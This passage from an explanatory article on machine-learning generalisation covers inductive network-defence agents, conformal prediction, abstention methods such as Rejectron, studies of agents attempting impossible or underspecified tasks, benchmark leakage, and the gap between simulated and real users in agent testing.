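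P(a, i) = exp(fₐ(zᵢ)) / Σ exp(f_b(zⱼ)), where the sum runs over all actions b and computers j

An extra computer adds terms to the sum. One inductive agent receives information only about each computer's surroundings, up to two links away, while the other also receives a summary of the whole network.

#### Renumbering and adding computers

King's group first trained the agents on a network of 13 machines from a public contest. Each score in the table is the sum of an agent's average losses over games of three lengths against two attackers, so scores closer to zero are better.

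| Agent | Unchanged network | All computers renumbered | One computer added | Eight computers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-bound | −57.30 | −1,950.72 | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Inductive, local view | −62.08 | Changed by less than 2% | Slightly worse | Had difficulty |
| Inductive, with network summary | −60.14 | Changed by less than 2% | Slightly worse | Had difficulty |

The identity-bound agent was the best of the three on the network it was trained on, by about 5% to 8%. When the researchers renumbered the computers but left the network otherwise unchanged, it did about as badly as an agent that acts at random. When they added a computer, it could not produce an action because it had no parameters for the new machine.

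Both inductive agents ran in every case, but they struggled when eight new user computers nearly doubled the number of places to attack. Removing a server also hurt the agent with a local view. It kept defending the part of the network with the company's servers and rarely protected the users' part, because it had no information about where defence was most needed.

#### Entirely new networks

In another simulation, the researchers trained each agent on a single random network and tested it on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker took over no computers.

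| Agent | 10 computers | 20 computers | 40 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent that reads a fixed list | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.168 |
| Identity-bound | 0.425 | −0.133 | −0.097 |
| Inductive, local view | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
| Inductive, with network summary | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |
| Inductive, from earlier work | 0.738 | −0.039 | −0.030 |

An inductive design lets an agent act in a new network but does not guarantee that it will act well. The agent in the last row could run on any network and had scored about as well in training as the others, but it failed on new networks of 20 and 40 computers. King and colleagues suggest that it explored less during training, or that adding up information from all the computers worked badly when some networks had more links than others.

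Agents trained on the largest network did best, perhaps because they saw more varied situations. The researchers then took the two agents trained on networks of 40 computers and tested them on networks of up to 100. The agent with a summary of the whole network stayed near perfect up to about 50 computers, then declined faster than the agent with a local view. The summary is useful, but it may look very different when the network is twice the size.

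#### A new attacker

An agent may also face an unfamiliar opponent. The researchers slowed the contest's two attackers by making them skip about half their turns, which should make defence easier. The contest's best entry had a separate policy for each attacker and a rule for choosing between them. Against a slowed attacker, the rule chose the wrong policy, and the entry's losses grew by up to 1,982%. King's identity-bound agent used one policy for both attackers and did about as well as before or better. An agent that copes with new attacker behaviour can therefore still fail when the computers are renumbered.

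In a later contest, the network's size and layout changed from game to game. King's group entered five inductive agents, each responsible for one part of the network. They finished fifth, behind four entries with hand-written rules but ahead of every other entry that had learned its policy. All these results come from simulations of at most 128 computers.

### Comparing the remedies

#### More varied training

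More training environments helped in Procgen and in π0.5's new homes, but variety can also make training harder. In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019) adapted a test that biologists have used with chimpanzees and crows. On a small grid, an agent has to move a stick out of the way and reach food in a tube with a trap. An agent trained on one version solved that version in all five training runs but failed every altered version.

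The researchers then trained agents on puzzles that varied in layout, colours and which object served as the tool. The best agents solved 24% of new puzzles where all three changed, 40% where only the tool changed, 2% where only the layout changed and none where only the colours changed. The agents solved only about a quarter of puzzles like those they had practised on, so the scores reflect weak learning as well as poor generalisation. Wenke and colleagues thought the same agents might succeed with more computing power.

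#### Randomisation

Developers can easily create variety in a simulator by randomly changing properties such as friction or surface texture, though they can change only the properties they think of. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this randomisation works partly because the agent can no longer be sure which environment it is in, so it has to learn behaviour that succeeds without that knowledge.

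Sometimes it is better to design an agent to handle variation than to train it on that variation. King's group could have renumbered the computers at random throughout training, but 13 computers can be numbered in about 6.2 billion ways. The inductive agents treat all these numberings alike without extra training. Renumbering would also have left the identity-bound agent with no way to handle a fourteenth computer.

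#### Learned simulators

A learned simulator is a model, trained on recordings of real environments, that predicts what will happen after each action. An agent can practise in it without breaking anything. Its predictions are guesses in situations the recordings don't cover, and an agent that practises in only one simulator learns to act as if those guesses were correct. If the sign always means A in the simulator, the delivery robot learns to try A every time, which is the most expensive policy in the table.

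Ghosh's group show that this problem affects any single model of the environment fitted to limited data, however sophisticated. A better approach is to train the agent in several simulators that all fit the recordings but differ elsewhere, and to reward it for its average result across them. The agent can then learn that looking through the window is worthwhile. Building even one consistent simulator is difficult when the agent works from images, so LEEP uses different subsets of the real training levels instead.

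#### Exploring after arrival

Even an agent trained for many possible environments has to observe a new one to find out what it is like. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that current models can do this very well when they keep a full record of what they have tried and mistakes do little harm. But exploration takes time, and an agent has to learn during training that it is worthwhile, which it has no reason to do if it has only worked in familiar environments.

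The two-door example also shows that some ways of exploring are safer than others. If a wrong door locks behind the robot, it can no longer try A and then B, but it can still look through the window. In a new calendar program, the office assistant can read the help pages, open menus and check an existing entry's contents before it presses "delete".

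## How can a system, or its tester, tell that a case is unfamiliar?

A system that recognises an unfamiliar case can abstain by declining to answer or act, or by handing the case to a person. Common warning signs are low confidence, distance from the training data and disagreement between models. Each can miss an error that the system makes with confidence.

### Why the usual warning signs fail

Many models give a probability with each answer, but a high probability doesn't show that a case is familiar, because it comes from the same fitted rule as the answer. Suppose a customer watches x more hours of crime series a week than average, and the model puts the probability that she will like a new thriller at σ(2x), with σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. Every customer in the training data had an x between −1 and 1, which gives probabilities from 12% to 88%. For a customer with x = 5, the model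 predicts 99.995%, although it has no data on anyone like her. If the film company ignored only predictions below 80%, it would still accept this one.

The company could instead measure how far a customer's embedding lies from the nearest ones in the training data. That would catch the customer with x = 5, but it would miss any difference that the embedding leaves out, such as a dislike of dubbing. Distance also causes false alarms. A calendar program with a dark background may look nothing like the training screens and still work the same way.

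If the company trains several models and they fill the gaps in the data differently, disagreement between them is a warning sign that a case is unfamiliar. But models with the same data and the same inductive bias may fill the gaps in the same way. If five copies of the office assistant have all learned to find "Save" by its position, they will agree even when "Delete" is in that position and they are about to press it.

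### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-back cases to put a range around each new prediction. For example, the film company might want ranges that contain the true rating at least 80% of the time.

1. It holds back one rating from each of nine customers who took no part in training.
2. It subtracts the model's prediction from each rating. Say the differences are +0.1, −0.3, +0.4, −0.5, +0.6, −0.8, +0.9, −1.2 and +1.5.
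3. It ignores the signs and takes the k-th smallest difference. For n ratings and a target of 1 − α, k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest difference is 1.2.
4. It gives every new customer a range of 1.2 stars either side of the prediction. A prediction of 3.5 becomes a range from 2.3 to 4.7.

The guarantee holds only if the nine customers and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that the ten were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new customer's error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but with wide ranges. The 80% is an average, so the ranges may fail much more often for some customers than for others.

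The assumption fails for a new population. Suppose customers in the second country give one star more than those in the first would, and the errors are otherwise the same. Adding 1 to each of the nine differences leaves only five of them within 1.2 of zero, so the ranges would be right about 56% of the time. They would be no wider than before, so the company would get no warning.

The company could treat each country as one case, with a single error score. The guarantee would then be valid for a new country if it were exchangeable with the old ones, but an 80% guarantee requires at least four countries and a 95% guarantee at least 19. An agent's situations may also not be exchangeable with the recorded ones, because they depend partly on its own actions.

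### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a learner can do without exchangeability if it may abstain and if it sees the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to answer. It is therefore a transductive learner in Vapnik's sense. Their algorithm, Rejectron, does not wait for models to disagree by chance. It searches for the disagreement:

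1. Train a rule h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Among all the candidate rules that also fit those examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of them, reject every input on which the two differ.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no candidate disagrees with h on more than a share ε.

The true rule is one of the candidates, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs it still answers, the search would find a rule that disagrees with h that often, and the algorithm would continue. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. All the candidates agree on the training examples, so the algorithm never rejects those examples, which makes it unlikely to reject many new inputs of the same sort.

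With n training examples, n test inputs and candidate rules of VC dimension v, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

ε = √( 2v · log₂(2n) / n ) + log₂(1/δ) / n

The learner then gets at most a share ε of the test inputs wrong and rejects at most a share ε of ordinary inputs, even if an adversary who knows h chooses the test inputs. For the rectangles on the chart of running time against release year, v is 4. If δ is 1%, ε is about 11% with 10,000 examples and 1.3% with a million.

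#### Conditions and price

The guarantee requires the correct rule to stay the same between training and use, so it does not cover viewers who react differently to dubbing. It also requires one of the candidate rules to fit perfectly. If the best rule is wrong in 2% of cases, no algorithm can guarantee that both shares stay below 5%.

To bring ε down to 1%, the learner also needs roughly 100 times as many labelled examples as ordinary learning without a shift, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that on some problems no learner can avoid this. It needs a large batch of test inputs too. The film company can use the viewing lists of its 5,000 newcomers, but the office assistant gets one screen at a time, so it could only run such a check afterwards, for instance on each day's screens.

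The method's main drawback is that its guarantee limits rejections only for ordinary inputs. The rejection rate for new inputs can exceed the rate for ordinary ones by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the worst case, the learner avoids errors in the second country by giving no one there an answer. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where some groups are missing from the training data, because rejecting some groups more often than others can also harm people. They recommend collecting more varied data.

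#### Why the learner has to see the test inputs

A system that decides case by case whether to abstain may accept an input it gets wrong, and someone who finds that input can submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser's group tested this on handwritten letters by adding thousands of near-copies of misclassified images to a test set. They ran SelectiveNet, a leading method at the time, which learns when to abstain without seeing the test inputs. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters, 0.81% on a set that mixed in capitals it had not trained on, and 76.78% on the set with the copies. A single copy looks normal, but thousands of them form a suspicious cluster. In the same experiments, a simple classifier trained to tell test inputs from training inputs rejected most of the copies and most of the capitals. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits this work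 with proving that guarantees against such inputs require unlabelled test inputs.

### Do agents stop or ask when a task is beyond them?

The fine-tuned agent in the experiment by Lv's group almost never refused an impossible task, but it was small and had met only solvable tasks in training. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested nine more capable models. To create impossible tasks, they ran three leading models on tasks from four public benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that over 94% of a sample of 283 were impossible. They instructed each model to judge whether a task was feasible and to stop if it was not.

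The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Impossible tasks it tried anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

The models that solved the most tasks were not the best at recognising impossible ones. Caution may explain part of the difference, since a model that always stopped would score a perfect zero in the last column. Results were worst on τ-bench, a set of multi-step customer-service tasks, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried 99.1% of the impossible tasks. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor lowered the average rate of such attempts from 54.6% to 17.5%, which suggests that many models can spot a missing tool when asked to look for one.

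A task can also be possible but incompletely described. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made each task's goal, context or constraints vague or left them out. They ran five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear context mainly made the agents use more text. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

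An agent with an unclear goal has trouble finishing, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent that is missing a constraint can finish easily and never find out that something was wrong. Huang and colleagues estimate that if users had answered every question the agents did ask, more tasks would have been completed but most of the violations would have remained. Some of these violations are hard to blame on the agent, because the scoring included rules that nobody had told it. How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model, so a company that changes only the program around its assistant may change how readily the assistant asks.

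### How familiar cases leak into a test

A tester can also wrongly believe that a case is new. Splitting data by record, the mistake in the walking-speed example, has been normal practice for recommenders. In *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice*, Schnabel, Wan and Yang (2022) reviewed 223 papers from three leading conferences between 2016 and 2021. The usual test hides one item from each user's history, so the model has trained on every user in the test. Nearly all the papers tested only on known users and items, even when their methods could have handled new ones.

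The leak is harder to notice in graphs. Suppose Clara has ten ratings, and the tester hides two but leaves the rest of her links in the training graph. An identity-bound model then fits her embedding to the other eight ratings, which it could not do for a real newcomer. If the tester instead removes Clara and all her links from training and reveals the eight ratings only at test time, only an inductive model can use them. The two tests can therefore rank the models in opposite orders. A hidden link may also remain in another form, such as when the tester deletes "Clara liked film 7" but leaves "film 7 was liked by Clara".

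Holding a tool out of the last stage of training doesn't ensure that it is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web, because the model may already have read the tool's manual, its source code and other people's questions about it. Fang and colleagues suggest this as a reason some commercial models did well on AppWorld's familiar apps. Cheng and colleagues found more direct signs of prior exposure when several models still answered a benchmark task correctly after the tools needed to find the answer were removed.

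Choosing settings can also leak information about the test set. On the FTRL benchmark, Fang and colleagues followed an earlier protocol and chose each method's settings by its score on the test set. This makes all the scores somewhat too high, but affects comparisons between them less. For the test with held-out functions, they chose settings using 300 examples set aside from the training data.

### Which kind of test shows what?

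| Test | What is new to the model | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out applications | The program and its commands | Most commands do familiar jobs |
| Held-out functions | The job that a command does | Someone has to decide what counts as one function |
| Private test set | The particular tasks | Outsiders cannot check the tasks for errors |
| Newly built environment | The program, if nobody has published it | The design may copy well-known programs |
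| Simulated users | The conversation | Simulators may not behave like people |

Testing an agent on held-out applications shows whether it can do a familiar job in a new program, while testing it on held-out functions shows whether it can do a new job. The second result depends on how reliable the function labels are. Three people who checked the labels used by Fang's group agreed with one another in 85% to 89% of cases.

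A test's size and difficulty matter as much as its novelty. FTRL also has a test with five held-out subjects, such as sports and zoology. After ordinary training, the four-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 on these subjects and only 34.8 on familiar ones, so the unfamiliar questions were evidently easier. The held-out test also had only 32 questions. If each answer were marked right or wrong, a score near 60% would have a standard error of almost nine points, more than twice ToolCompass's 3.6-point lead.

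Private tests make memorisation less likely, but when testers run a company's model on the company's own servers, the company receives the tasks. A newly written program avoids this problem the first time someone uses it, but its builders still need to check where its content comes from. In *AM-Bench*, for example, GPT-5.6-Sol helped draft the incomplete versions of the tasks and was also one of the models tested, though Huang and colleagues reviewed the drafts.

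### Simulated users and real ones

Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer, because people are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on the 165 tasks of τ-bench with 451 people and 31 simulators as customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

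The simulators were easier customers than people because they gave more of the necessary details at the start and rarely showed annoyance. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Success rates with four models trained specially to imitate users were lower than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task. Rewriting one simulator's instructions to correct the known faults made it less like people overall.

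The automatic scoring was also unreliable. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% failed or only partly successful. The human judgements can also be wrong, since a customer may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong order.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulator could move an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Chance may explain part of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because each task had only five simulated runs.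 An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time.

Success also varied between groups of people. The table compares American participants who speak Standard American English with those who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

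The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, but the overall difference between dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for AAVE speakers, so a test with simulated users would have missed the problem where it was worst. In both studies, participants played customers by following written instructions, and real customers with their own money at stake may differ from simulators even more.

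### A test that would support the claim

Suppose the office assistant's developer claims that the assistant can use calendar programs it was not trained on. The following procedure would give good evidence for that claim and, with small changes, also works for new users or environments.

1. State what is unseen and what the assistant will know about it. "Consumer calendar programs that come with a written description" is a claim that someone can test, while "any software" is not.
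2. Set aside whole programs before training starts, along with their manuals and every recording of their use. Set aside another group of programs for choosing settings. If the underlying model has read much of the web, write new programs and keep them private until the test.
3. Look for prior knowledge. Remove the tools that a task needs and see whether the assistant still produces the right answer.
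4. Separate novelty from difficulty. Train a second copy with some data from the test programs and give both copies the same tasks, as the *WILDS* researchers did with wheat fields. If retraining is impossible, matched tasks in familiar programs are a weaker substitute.
5. Change one thing at a time, such as the names of commands, the order of steps or the replies, to find out what the assistant relies on.
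6. Mix ordinary tasks with impossible ones and with tasks that lack a goal or a constraint. Count both the times it should have stopped or asked and the times it did so for no reason.
7. Use simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people from different groups. Zhou and colleagues recommend this and advise testers to report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.
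8. Report the results for each program, including the worst, and base the margin of error on the number of programs.

The last step often shows that a test has established little. If the assistant handles 16 out of 20 new programs, its success rate is 80% with a standard error of about nine points, however many bookings it made in each. Detecting rare disasters takes even more programs. If 14% of all calendar programs would lead the assistant into a mistake it could not undo, a test on 20 programs would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.
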